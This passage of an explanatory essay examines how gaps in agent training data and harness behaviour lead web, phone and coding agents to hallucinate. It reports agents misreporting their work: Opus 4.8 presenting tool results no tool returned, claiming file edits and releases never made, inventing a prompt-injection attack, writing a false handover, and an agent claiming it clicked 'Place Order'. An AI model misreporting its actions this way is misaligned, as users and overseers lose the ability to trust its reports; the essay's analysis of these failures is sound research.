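The offline test has the same limitation. Suppose an agent picks Springfield, Missouri, instead of Springfield, Illinois. On a live site, the next page would show Missouri, and the agent would have to notice and correct the mistake. The dataset has no such page because no worker made that choice, so the test marks the step wrong and shows the agent the next recorded page, with Illinois selected and a history that matches. Even with this correction after every miss, the best model in the table completed only 5.2% of whole tasks on familiar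 websites.

The test can also mark good actions as wrong. Mind2Web accepts only one recorded route, so *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) adds alternative valid actions, as AgentNetBench does. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes an agent that clicks a text box before typing in it, which counts as an error because the recorded action in Mind2Web is to type without clicking first.

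### What happened on live websites

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested agents on live websites, where the agents had to deal with the results of their actions. The researchers first checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated solutions. They then built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 old, rewritten and new tasks on 136 websites. At least two people judged each run.

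| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

These scores were far below the roughly 90% that developers had reported for some agents on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. That benchmark was easier. A simple program that ran a Google search and opened one result solved 51% of a sample of its tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

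Operator could recover from some mistakes. In a task that specified black blazers, it selected blue by accident, then corrected the filter. Most of its failures, 57.7%, involved filters and sorting. For example, it searched for cars from 2001 to 2012 when the task specified 2004 to 2012. The correct years were in the instruction, so missing information cannot explain that error.

The same is true of one of the clearest hallucinations. A task asked for cars near Kentwood, Michigan, and Browser Use presented its results as matching, but the locations in its own list included Wisconsin and California. The agent therefore had the information that contradicted its claim. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that runs the leaderboard, tells developers to leave agents' final answers out of automatic scoring because invented content can make a failed run look successful.

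Agents have since improved so much that the benchmark is close to solved. Careerflow, which carries out the benchmark's human evaluations, lists Hark Handoff at 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 at 97.3% on the leaderboard in *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. Both completed at least 96% of the hardest tasks. The comparison with 2025 is not exact because the maintainers replace tasks when websites change, according to Hugging Face's *Online Mind2Web*.

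None of these studies isolates missing context as the cause of agents' failures. Xue and colleagues compared finished agents that differed in their models and software, and the dataset studies did not train matched models with and without the information behind an action. The recent scores don't settle the question either, because Xue and colleagues removed ambiguous tasks, so an agent can usually find what it needs in the instruction or on the website. An agent could score very well on the remaining tasks and still approve an expense claim without looking for the manager's email.

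## Phone and desktop recordings: from single screenshots to continuous video

Mind2Web could store each page's code alongside its screenshot, but phone apps and desktop programs often provide only an incomplete outline of what is on the screen, so their recordings are mainly screenshots. What an agent can learn from them depends on how often the recording software took a screenshot and which one it paired with each action.

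### One screenshot per action

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) released 715,142 recordings of phone tasks, containing about 5.7 million screens. Paid raters worked on simulated phones on a desktop computer, using a mouse in place of a finger and a separate box for typing. The researchers started each task from a random screen so that the recordings would show how raters found their way, which Mind2Web's rehearsed recordings rarely show.

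The software sampled the screen and the mouse ten times a second and reduced each gesture to two points, where the finger went down and where it came up. A gesture is a tap if the points nearly coincide and a drag otherwise. Suppose a rater drags slowly through a settings menu and stops when "Bluetooth" comes into view. The training step pairs both points with the screen from before the drag, although she chose the second point because she saw "Bluetooth", which that screen doesn't show. This loss is fairly harmless under the scoring, which counts two scrolls as a match if both are vertical or both are horizontal.

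Raters also cut sequences of about two to five frames out of longer recordings and wrote an instruction for each, such as "add item to cart". This produced 26,303 of the tasks but removed the screens that came before each sequence. If a shopper picked a shoe size from a chart three screens earlier, the shortened recording includes her choice but not the chart.

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced a smaller and more varied collection called AndroidControl. Twenty annotators spent a year recording 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps. Each controlled a real phone through a web page, which displayed a new screenshot after every action and added the same image to the record. This simple setup gives the demonstrator and the learner nearly the same view. A notification that came and went between two screenshots is missing from the data,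 but the annotator would have missed it too, unless she glanced at the phone.

The record doesn't cover what annotators knew before they started. In the last four months of collection, they played 20 invented people, each with an address, a job, relatives and weekend plans. *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025), which uses part of the collection, notes that many instructions draw on these profiles. If an annotator typed her character's address into a delivery form and the instruction didn't include it, the record would show no source for the address. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for unambiguous instructions that anyone could follow. One of them, about sharing a book with a friend, includes the friend's full email address.

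### When the agent gets text instead of pictures

Li and colleagues gave their own agent a list of elements from each screen's accessibility tree instead of the screenshots. They first filtered out elements without text, except for switches and text fields. They also discarded any click that matched no element in the tree, which happened when the tree lacked the target or the person had tapped an empty area. Training therefore didn't reward the agent for clicking things missing from the tree.

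The discarded clicks stayed in the agent's history, which lists each past action with a result such as "successful". Li and colleagues point out that recorded actions nearly always worked, but live actions can fail because the screen is out of sync or the target can't be found. An agent trained on these histories gets little practice at checking whether its last tap worked, which could encourage the self-delusion described earlier, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

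Other losses are harder to filter out. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) also builds a text version of AndroidControl from the trees, which omits colours, icon names, keyboards and web pages shown inside apps. If a person taps a red warning icon, the text doesn't show that the icon is red or a warning.

Android in the Wild has no trees, so Rawles and colleagues used software to detect text and icons in the screenshots. In their standard test set, 33% of tasks include at least one tap that lands on no detected element. A language model that could only choose from the detected elements could not reproduce those taps, even though the person's target may have been visible in the screenshot.

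### Wrong labels

Some recorded actions don't fit their screens because the labels are wrong. *Android in the Zoo* (2024) reports many mismatches between screenshots and instructions in Android in the Wild, and ten annotators checked a sample by hand. For *AMEX* (2024), reviewers rechecked test tasks on which an agent had scored poorly and found that bad labels were the main cause. The agent's actions matched the reviewers' judgments more often than the original labels did.

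*SpiritSight Agent* (2025) describes an automatic clean-up of the same data. GPT-4o received the task, the labelled action and the screens before and after it, and judged whether the action was reasonable. About 640,000 steps remained. This check can catch taps unrelated to the task, but the later screen may also make an action look reasonable when it was a lucky guess or relied on knowledge the earlier screen didn't show. For example, if someone opens the second of three unnamed folders and finds the right file, the next screen makes the tap seem justified, even though nothing on the earlier screen indicated which folder to open.

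*AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) found faults in AndroidControl too: vague instructions, steps where only one of several valid actions counted as correct, and labels that contradicted the current screen. Labels that contradict the screen could teach a model to ignore it, just as missing context might. Anyone who blames missing context for an agent's behaviour therefore has to rule out labelling mistakes first.

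Cleaning a dataset can create new gaps if it removes a page that explains a later action. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) filtered several phone datasets, and removing noisy pages caused the largest reduction, especially in AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, a collection of tasks that span several apps.

### Turning a desktop recording into training steps

AgentNet, OpenCUA's desktop dataset, began as video. Its recording tool ran in the background on annotators' own computers and captured the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and accessibility trees. About 12,000 of the released tasks come from Windows, and about 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu. Wang and colleagues asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and accepted recordings that contained mistakes, so that models could learn to recover from them. As estimated with GPT-4o, 30.6% of the tasks involve more than one application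 or website. A video like this would have included the clerk's email if she had opened it on the recorded screen during the task.

Fixed rules merge the raw events into actions, and each rule discards something that a person might have reacted to:

| Raw events | Recorded action | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer movements | Start and end positions, usually treated as the lead-up to a click or drag | Pauses over an icon or menu |
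| Turns of the scroll wheel | One scroll in one direction, with the total distance | Items that passed by on the way |
| Consecutive key presses | One piece of typed text | Suggestions that appeared during typing |
| Ctrl and C together | One keyboard shortcut | Very little |

The rules keep some pointer movements as separate actions, so a pause over a menu is sometimes kept as its own step. These movements make up about 9% of actions on Windows and macOS and 4.5% on Ubuntu.

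The software then picks one video frame for each action. To avoid revealing the target of a click, it searches backwards from the moment the pointer started moving and takes the last visually distinct frame. After the final action, it adds a closing frame paired with an instruction to stop. The other frames don't become training screenshots.

### Too early and too late

Suppose someone wants last month's invoice from a supplier's website. She makes a selection at 4 seconds, and the new page finishes loading at 10 seconds. At 12 seconds she moves the pointer towards a heading called "Account", and at 13 seconds a menu opens beneath it. She clicks "Download invoices" in that menu at 14 seconds. The training step for this click could use any of these frames:

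| Frame | What the model would see |
|---|---|
| 9 seconds, halfway between the two actions | A page that is still loading |
| Just before 12 seconds, before the pointer moves | The loaded page with the menu closed |
| Just after 13 seconds | The open menu, with the pointer still on "Account" |
| 14 seconds, at the click | The open menu, with the pointer on "Download invoices" |

Wang and colleagues' rule would select the frame from just before 12 seconds, assuming the program had merged the pause over "Account" into the click. The model would then be trained to click a spot where the frame shows no "Download invoices" entry. From many steps like this, it may learn to click where menu entries usually appear without first opening the menu. Its guesses would often be right on familiar websites, but they would still be hallucinated actions.

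The frame at 14 seconds causes the opposite problem, because a model could score well by finding the pointer and clicking there without reading the menu. In live use, the pointer stays wherever the previous action left it, so clicking there would be useless.

The frame from just after 13 seconds is the best of the four. A program could try to select it by taking the latest frame in which the screen has changed but the pointer has not reached the target. Recording without a visible pointer would also help, although many buttons change colour when the pointer is over them, which still reveals the target.

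OpenCUA's automatic check of each step compares the screens before and after the action, so it might catch some of these cases. Counting the rejected steps whose target was missing from the early frame would give a rough measure of how often this happens.

### Does continuous video help?

*CUA-Suite* argues for keeping the whole video. Its main dataset, VideoCUA, covers about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications, including the 3D program Blender and the office suite LibreOffice. The 55 hours of video contain about six million frames and average roughly 20 seconds per task. A log records clicks, drags, scrolls and key presses to the millisecond.

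The paper argues that sparse screenshots omit the visual feedback between actions, such as hover effects and loading indicators. The invoice menu is an example of how this could matter. Video also lets someone replace a badly chosen frame, such as one that misses the menu, which isn't possible with a dataset of single screenshots.

The paper's comparison of dataset sizes is weaker. It converts the two million screenshots in another dataset, ScaleCUA, into less than 20 hours of video by counting each screenshot as one frame. But 30 frames from one second of an unchanging screen contain hardly more information than a single screenshot, while screenshots from separate steps usually differ. So VideoCUA's larger frame count doesn't show that it records more of what people reacted to.

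*CUA-Suite* leaves the comparison between agents trained on video and agents trained on screenshots to "future fine-tuning experiments". It instead tests two existing OpenCUA models on 256 of its tasks. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the last five recorded actions and one still image, but no video. The larger model's clicks and drags landed within 50 pixels of the recorded position 37.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the smaller model.

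Reviewers then checked 576 of the larger model's steps by hand. The model chose a suitable action in 85.9% of them, but when the action needed a position on the screen, it picked the right element only 52.4% of the time. In the painting program Krita, for instance, it aimed at the Layers panel on the far right when the correct tool was in the left sidebar. That mistake looks like trouble finding something on a crowded screen, which giving the model more frames might not fix.

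The choice of frame may have contributed, though. The test uses the frame halfway between two actions, like the one at 9 seconds in the invoice example, so that the pointer doesn't reveal the answer. If a page loads slowly, that frame may not contain the button. For a click that follows a recorded pointer movement, the test uses the earlier frame chosen for the movement. Half of the 256 tasks include both a prediction within 20 pixels of the target and one more than 500 pixels away. Misses that large could come from the model being confused or the target not being in the frame. The VideoCUA team has the full video, so it could check how often the target was visible and score those steps separately.

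### Giving agents more of the past

Experiments that vary how much history an agent receives come closest to testing the effect of missing context directly. Rawles and colleagues trained one small model on the current screen alone and another that also received the screens and actions from the two previous steps. *HiconAgent* compares the performance of Qwen2.5VL-3B, a model that reads text and images, on AndroidControl when given its last two actions with and without the matching screenshots.

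| Test | What the extra history contained | Steps right without it | Steps right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android in the Wild, standard tasks | Two past screens and actions | 68.7% | 73.1% |
| Android in the Wild, new apps and websites | Two past screens and actions | 52.2% | 59.7% |
| AndroidControl | Two past screens | 43.33% | 52.29% |

The AndroidControl comparison is more informative because only the screenshots changed. A gain of nearly nine points is large for two extra screenshots, so a list of past actions evidently leaves out information that an agent needs.

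Wang and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on 7,000 desktop tasks with one, three or five screenshots, including the current one, and tested them on OSWorld. The versions given several screenshots did substantially better than the one given a single screenshot. Going from three to five improved results little, used about 3,000 more tokens (the units in which a model processes text and images) and slowed training. Small differences on this benchmark are hard to trust. With random sampling switched off, they ran one OpenCUA model 16 times on each task from almost identical starting states, which differed in details such as the date. It solved 20.1% of tasks on a single attempt, but 38.6% on at least one of the 16.

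With three screenshots, replacing short descriptions of past actions with the model's longer reasoning did not help. Wang and colleagues suggest that the longer text may introduce hallucinations that distract the model. This is plausible, since a false statement in the reasoning at step 3 would still be in the history at step 8. However, a lower score doesn't measure how many false statements there were.

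Extra screenshots can also mislead a model. In one example from *HiconAgent*, the task is to turn on breaking news alerts with vibration in the CNN app. The base model correctly tries to switch vibration on when given no history or one past step, but when given two past steps, it says vibration is already on and declares the task finished. The current screen is available in all three cases, so the false claim comes from misusing the screens, not from missing one. *HiconAgent*'s own model, which was trained on histories of varying length, correctly clicks the switch. This is a single illustrative case, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

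*HiconAgent* also tests the effect of dropping past screenshots partway through the model's layers to save computing power. Under this compression, the base model's score fell from 52.29% to 47.34%. HiconAgent's model, which was trained on both full and compressed histories, scored 52.40% under the same compression. Models may therefore be able to adapt to compressed histories if trained on them, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

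All these scores measure whether an agent completed a step or task correctly. If an agent without past screenshots types the wrong order number, it may have invented the number or copied another one from the current screen, but the scores treat both as the same error. The experiments therefore show that missing screens cause wrong actions, but not how many of those actions are hallucinated.

They also don't show whether the harm comes from training or from use. Rawles and colleagues and Wang and colleagues gave each model the same amount of history when it trained and when it acted, so a model with more screenshots may have done better only because it had more information when it acted. To isolate the effect of training, an experimenter could train one copy of a model with one screenshot per step and another with three, then give both copies test steps where no screenshot contains the order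 number. The experimenter could then measure how often each copy makes up a number and how often it looks for one.

### Missing screens and outdated screens

An agent can also read a screen correctly but act after the screen has changed. A person watches the screen while moving the mouse, but an agent usually sees only one screenshot while it decides what to do. tianpan.co's *The GUI Agent That Clicked the Right Button on the Wrong Screen* gives the example of search results that are still loading. The agent decides to click the third result, more results load above it, and the click opens a different page.

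The article cites a mean gap of 6.51 seconds between observing and acting but doesn't mention that this figure comes from only ten tasks. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on these OSWorld tasks on a virtual Ubuntu computer and measured the time from when the software captured the screenshot to when it sent the mouse or keyboard command. The gaps ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. In a separate test on a simple checkout page, the same model averaged 4.06 seconds. A delay of several seconds seems typical of that set-up, but ten tasks with one model can't establish a general average, and a faster model would shorten the gap.

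A click on an outdated screen is wrong but not hallucinated, because the screenshot the agent saw supported it. But the click can lead to a false belief. In Xu's checkout test, another window covered the "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot. All 45 clicks hit that window, yet the agent consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order". If that report goes into the history and the agent doesn't check the next screenshot, it will continue as if it had placed the order.

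AgentNet's frame rule creates a similar gap in the training data. The model sees a screenshot taken before the pointer moved, but the person kept watching the screen until she clicked. If a warning appeared in between and she clicked "Cancel" because of it, the data pairs "Cancel" with a screen that has no warning.

The two problems need different remedies. Xu's software compares the screen with the original screenshot just before each click and stops the action if something has changed. The check takes less than a tenth of a second and caught the change in all 180 trials with visible windows. A check like this would help when a search list has moved, but a new screenshot of the expense form would still not contain the manager's email.

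## Coding logs and fabricated tool results

Coding agents work mostly with text, so a log can record exactly what they read, without anyone having to choose video frames. Logs of human programmers' work have more gaps because people learn much of what they need outside the editor.

Suppose a programmer raises a time limit in a payment program from 30 to 60 seconds. She has read the file and seen a test fail with a timeout error. She has also checked the payment company's documentation in her browser, and a colleague has told her that the company's servers slow down at the end of the month. Different records keep different parts of this:

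| Record | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Commit (a saved set of changes) | The old and new text, with a short message | The failed test, the documentation, the colleague's remark and anything she tried and undid |
| Editor log | Her keystrokes, the files she opened and often her terminal | The documentation and the remark |
| Screen video | Everything on the recorded screen, including the browser | The remark, if he said it aloud |
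| Agent transcript | Each command and the text it returned | Whatever the harness or a later export cut |

The commit records the change from 30 to 60 but not the reason for it. If a model trained on the commit alone later explains a similar edit by citing slow servers, it has made that reason up. Researchers have long known that such records are incomplete. Yamashita, Petrillo and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Data From A Longitudinal Software Maintenance Experiment*, released screen videos of professional programmers alongside their editor logs.

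### Edits that the recorder missed

A more recent human dataset, p(doom)'s *crowd-code-dataset-1.0*, covers 25 people over six months of research programming. An extension for the VS Code and Cursor editors recorded character-level edits, movement between files and terminal use.

The extension logged changes to files, so anyone using the data has to rebuild each file by replaying its edits. The project's own notes, *crowd code*, explain that when a programmer ran `git pull`, which brings in colleagues' changes, the files on her disk changed but the log recorded nothing. If the pull added ten lines at the top of the payment file, the time limit moved from line 40 to line 50. The replay would then apply her edit to the time limit at line 50 of the old file, which holds different code. The training data would show a person changing the wrong line, with nothing to mark the example as faulty.

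The first version also missed changes outside the active editor. Version 2.0 records the workspace state as well as the edits, aiming for states "as close to human observations as possible". It also distinguishes the person's edits from those made by AI assistants or outside programs such as git. This fixes the `git pull` problem, but the logs still don't include the colleague's remark.

### Transcripts made by agents

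Open sets of agent transcripts avoid most of these gaps because the demonstrator is a model in a harness. SWE-Gym (2024) used 491 successful transcripts to train coding agents, and SWE-smith (2025) used about 5,000. In both, a model fixed bugs in real Python projects by reading files, editing them and running commands. The model had no browser tab or colleague to give it information outside the transcript. If the harness showed it only part of a file, the transcript contains the same part.

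SWE-smith's transcripts come from SWE-agent, a harness that cuts a lot from what the agent sees. Its original 2024 version showed at most 100 lines of a file at a time and reduced all but the last five tool results to a single line each. When a command printed nothing, the harness sent the agent a message that the command had run successfully without output. This ruled out a crash or a lost result, either of which could also have left the output blank.

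If someone shortens the transcripts afterwards, the learner again sees less than the demonstrator did. A test log may run to thousands of lines, with the useful error in the middle. If the first agent read the whole log but the exported copy keeps only the beginning and end, the learner trains on a repair without seeing the reason for it, as with the commit.

### Loss masking

Transcripts contain many tool results, so a model trained to predict every word of a transcript would learn to write tool results itself. Trainers usually prevent this with loss masking, which keeps the results in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them.

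Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually came next. With masking, the loss is

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the t-th token and mₜ is 1 if the agent wrote that token and 0 otherwise. In a short transcript about the payment test, the mask would look like this:

| Part of the transcript | Source | mₜ |
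|---|---|---|
| Request to fix the failing payment test | User | 0 |
| Command to run the tests | Agent | 1 |
| "1 failed: timeout after 30 s" | Harness | 0 |
| "The test times out, so I'll raise the limit" | Agent | 1 |

The model reads the test result before it learns to write the last row, but earns nothing for predicting the result.

Masking offers only limited protection. Suppose an export drops the third row to save space. The last row still has a mask of 1, so the model learns to write about a timeout that appears nowhere in its input. Masking stops the model from learning to write the harness's output, but it doesn't stop the model from learning to state results in its own prose. Anyone who cuts a tool result would also have to mask the sentences that depend on it. Masking also applies only to this stage of training. The model was trained earlier on many web pages that show a command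 followed by its output, and it can imitate them.

Early language-model agents often fabricated tool results. *ReAct* (2022), by Yao and colleagues, popularised a format in which the model writes a thought and an action, and a line beginning "Observation:" then gives the result. Since the model was continuing all of this as one document, after requesting a search it would also write the "Observation:" line, with an invented result, and reason from it. The usual fix was a stop string, which made the software halt the model as soon as it began that line. The software then ran the real search and pasted in the result.

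Without the stop string, an agent's own guess takes the place of the real tool result in its history. This is a version of the self-delusion in the prize-or-frog game.

Current systems separate tool results from the model's own text more firmly. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* describes developers returning results in labelled blocks inside a user message, which the model doesn't write. The model can still claim in its own message that a result arrived when none did.

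### The Opus 4.8 reports

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and promoted it as more honest. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that the model "catches its own bugs instead of declaring victory early", as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. Within days, Claude Code users were reporting that the model had presented results no tool had returned.

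These are user reports, not measurements. Many reached a wider audience through two 2026 articles, Yurukusa's *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* and *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week*. Yurukusa runs Claude Code around the clock and sells a handbook on such failures, so the framing of the reports calls for some caution. The numbered entries are public bug reports on GitHub.

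| Report | What the agent had | What it stated |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 63538 | A batch of tool calls, partly cancelled or apparently empty | Invented output, and even an invented instruction from the user |
| Issue 63884 | Parallel tasks still running | Their results |
| Flight search | A search that had not returned | $891 per person; the real price was about $645 |
| 10 June | No tool call in the raw log | That a tool had run |
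| 12 June | No matching tool calls in the logs | That it had edited files and created a GitHub release |

By 3 June the two numbered issues had 15 and 11 reactions from other users. These reactions suggest that several people recognised the problem, but they don't measure how often it happened.

In the first row, the observation was missing because of the harness. Claude Code can send several tool calls at once, and for a long time one failure cancelled the others. An agent might search the code for a word, list the changed files and read a configuration file in one batch. If the search found no match, it ended with exit code 1, which counts as an error, and the other two calls never returned their results. According to Yurukusa, Opus 4.8 sometimes filled such gaps with the output it expected. Yurukusa also describes the model sending harmless commands such as `echo alive` after an error.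 That looks like a sensible way to check whether the shell still worked, which is what an agent should do when a result is missing.

Cancellation can't be the whole explanation. Developers were already complaining about cancelled calls months earlier, with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has since removed much of the behaviour. Matins (2026) reported in early May that failed read-only commands no longer cancelled the calls made alongside them. In early June, Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161* (2026) described the same change for failed shell commands in general. The report of 12 June came from a later version, 2.1.173, and in that case, as on 10 June, there was no tool call that could have been cancelled. The flight search wasn't cancelled either, and the agent only had to wait.

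So something about the model probably matters as well. Users said the problem disappeared or became much rarer when they switched back to Opus 4.7, which supports this. But Yurukusa had no controlled test, and people who switch models may also start a new session or send fewer calls at once. A Japanese article, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* (2026), adds that the software around a model, including its system prompt and the way it shortens old context, can change while the model's name stays the same. A better test would run one stored session with a half-cancelled batch many times through both models and count how often each reports that results are missing.

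### One night in detail

The fullest first-hand account is therealjhuber's *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*. He had Claude Code write changes to an app while a second agent, Codex, reviewed them. He had used Opus 4.7 for about ten days and moved to 4.8 when it came out.

On the night of 30 May, Claude sent the command to merge a change in the same batch as the command to read Codex's verdict. The verdict was "BLOCKED", but the merge had already gone through. Claude took the wrong action without the observation it needed because it had sent both commands together. This error can happen without a gap in the training data, although a model that has learned from many runs where the check always passed might well stop waiting for checks.

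Claude then began to fabricate findings. In a description of its changes, it wrote that it had found a prompt-injection attack (text planted in a file to hijack an agent). It searched for the attack, found nothing and withdrew the claim. Twelve minutes later it told therealjhuber about much the same attack and asked him how to proceed. He chose to investigate, and only then thought to ask whether the attack was real. Finally, he asked for a handover document and explicitly told Claude to keep it free of hallucinations. In it, Claude wrote that a command had returned a long run of numbers, when it had actually returned an empty list.

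Missing context does not easily explain that last case, because the agent received a valid observation, an empty list, and reported something else. therealjhuber suspects a combination of causes: some tool output that night really was unreliable, the session had been summarised repeatedly, and the agent's instructions contained many warnings about prompt injection, which made it more likely to invent an attack. The first false alarm was also in the history by the time of the second, so the model may have drawn on its own earlier invention. He admits that all of this is guesswork from outside, and the agent itself extracted the quotations from its transcript.

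### What Anthropic has disclosed

Yurukusa found no announcement of a fix by 12 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 came out on the day of release, so it is not a reply to the reports, but it defines a relevant category, "situational hallucinations", as errors about the model's own situation, such as behaving as though a tool were connected when none is. Anthropic tested for these with single-turn prompts that asked for unavailable tools or referred to missing material. Those prompts are very different from a session hours old in which two of five results have gone missing, so a model could do well on the tests and still fail in such a session.

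The same document reports that the model is much more honest in agentic work than earlier models, particularly about flawed code. It also labels two of its five examples of the model's shortcomings as a researcher "Fabrication". Both can be true, because admitting to a bug in code the model can see is a different skill from noticing that a result never arrived.

Anthropic discloses only that it trains on a broad mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and then does further training. Nobody outside the company can check whether Opus 4.8 learned from transcripts with missing results, how its trainers masked tool output, or whether they discarded sessions in which the harness had failed. Discarding those sessions would be a natural way to clean the data, but it would leave few examples of an agent saying that it got nothing back.

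The developer Ronacher has proposed a related cause for malformed tool calls. Claude Code repairs many such calls without telling the model. If Anthropic trains its models in a similar harness, he argues, malformed calls would succeed and the model would learn that they work. The missing context would be unusual, because the harness detects the mistake but doesn't show it to the model. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain invented results.

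Anthropic reported in its later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

### Observations lost during a long session

Even a model trained on complete transcripts can lose observations while it works. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, fills up with old output, and the harness has to make room. The release notes for Claude Code (Anthropic, 2026) describe two ways of doing this. Since February, Claude Code has saved any tool result longer than 50,000 characters to a file on disk; the limit used to be 100,000. An October update for VS Code and the desktop app summarises conversations of more than 200,000 tokens when the user leaves them idle, and may continue from the summary.

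A November change to Claude Code went in the opposite direction. Until then, an agent that reopened an unchanged file could receive a note saying so instead of the contents. The note was useful only while the earlier copy was still in view. If a summary had replaced that copy, the note would have referred the agent to text it no longer had. Claude Code now returns the contents again.

Dropping old results does little harm to coding agents, at least by the usual scores. In the 2024 tests of SWE-agent, the version that kept only the last five results in full solved 18% of 300 real bugs, compared with 15% for a version that kept everything. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer et al., 2025) compared replacing old results with a short placeholder to having a model summarise them. Using placeholders cost roughly half as much as keeping everything, and agents solved about as many problems with placeholders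 as with summaries. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the success rate was 54.8% with placeholders and 53.8% with the full history, a difference of about five problems in 500.

This contrasts with the phone agents that improved when they received past screenshots. The likely reason is that a coding agent can usually recover an observation by reopening a file or rerunning a test, while a notification that has disappeared from a phone can't be recovered. Some results can't be fetched again in code either, such as the reply to a payment already sent.

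These experiments measured how many problems the agents solved, not whether they made anything up. I expect placeholders to lead to fewer fabrications than summaries, because a placeholder shows that something is missing. A summary that wrongly records "tests passed" hides the gap, and the log that would contradict it is gone.

Restoring the missing tool results should also show whether an agent fabricates results because the harness dropped the real ones or because it learned to do so from shortened training transcripts. The fabrication should stop in the first case, but in the second it would continue in every harness, including those that lose nothing.

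### Writing down what the agent believes

In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), three GPT-4 agents had to search five rooms for bombs and defuse them by cutting wires in the right order. Each agent saw only the room it was in and remembered only the rules and the last two rounds, so it could easily forget where a bomb was. An agent that tried to inspect a bomb in an empty room got an error message.

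In one version of the game, the agents also kept a written belief state, a short text describing what they thought was true, such as the contents of each room and the wire order of each bomb. They updated it after every observation. The share of invalid actions fell from 28.2% to 13.9%. Teams defused every bomb with or without the belief state, but with it they needed an average of 12.3 rounds instead of 28.3.

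The result is striking for such a simple change, but it comes from three trials per version with a model from 2023. The figure for invalid actions also includes badly formatted replies and nonsense, so it is not a rate of hallucinated actions. The notes gave the agents an extra chance to think before acting, which may have helped by itself.

Notes written by the model can be wrong, as therealjhuber's handover document shows. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) therefore replaces them with a separate program that keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and updates it with Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The language model receives only those probabilities, not the raw history. One of the paper's two test tasks is the Tiger problem, a classic puzzle much like the prize and the frog. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent may listen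 before choosing. If listening is right 85% of the time, one growl from the left puts the probability that the tiger is there at 85%, and a second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%. The engine outperformed six alternatives on both tasks, including one in which the model tracked its beliefs in ordinary language.

The program needs a list of every possible state and the probability of each observation in each state, which is practical for two doors but not for a large codebase. But a coding harness could do a simpler version without probabilities. It already tracks which calls it sent, which returned, which it cancelled and which are still running, and it could show the model that list before each reply. The flight search would then appear as "still running" when the agent was about to quote a price. Yurukusa's free add-ons for Claude Code take a similar approach. One of them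 blocks any claim that a task is done until the agent has made a tool call to check it.

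## Synthetic trajectories and training environments that reward guessing

Recording people at work is slow and expensive, so developers also use language models to make trajectories. A model may invent the screens, write the instruction after the task is over, or act with help that the trained agent won't have. Each shortcut can produce actions that depend on information the agent never sees.

### Pages written to fit the action

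Tutorials explain what to do but leave out the screens. *Synatra* (Ou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply the missing screens for 25,000 articles from the advice site wikiHow. In the running example, a tutorial explains how to cancel a recurring payment on PayPal. The model makes up a specific case, a payment for Amazon Prime, and turns the advice into actions, typing "Amazon Prime" in the search bar and then clicking "Amazon Inc". It then writes the page the user would have seen between those two actions.

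The prompt requires that page to show the results of the earlier actions, so the search bar already contains "Amazon Prime". The page must also contain whatever the next action needs, such as a payment to Amazon to click. The model tags that element in the page's code, and the software removes the tag before training.

The model therefore works backwards from the answer. On the real site, the search might find nothing or the payment might appear under another company's name, but the invented pages never include these cases. An agent trained on them practises finding the right element but never has to notice when it's missing, unlike the Mind2Web models, which could answer "None of the above".

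Ou and colleagues' other source has the opposite weakness. They took real web pages and had the model invent a task and the actions that had supposedly led there, so the histories are, in their words, "simply hallucinated by an LLM". A history might include sorting a list by price when the page shows the list unsorted. An agent trained on many such examples could learn to trust its history over the screen.

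Two filters remove some bad examples. One rejects any action whose target isn't on the page, and the other rejects actions that a model predicts would change nothing. Neither tests whether the page matches what the real website would have shown.

Even so, the training sharply reduced the most obvious kind of hallucinated action, which is aimed at a page element that does not exist. Such actions made up 94.7% of those taken by CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, before training. After training on about 100,000 synthetic examples, they made up 0.7%, close to GPT-4-turbo's 0.56%. The starting figure is so high that the small model had probably not yet learned how to refer to page elements at all. The result is still evidence against a simple rule that training on invented observations makes agents hallucinate. The target was always on the page in these examples, and the agent learned to choose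 elements that were there.

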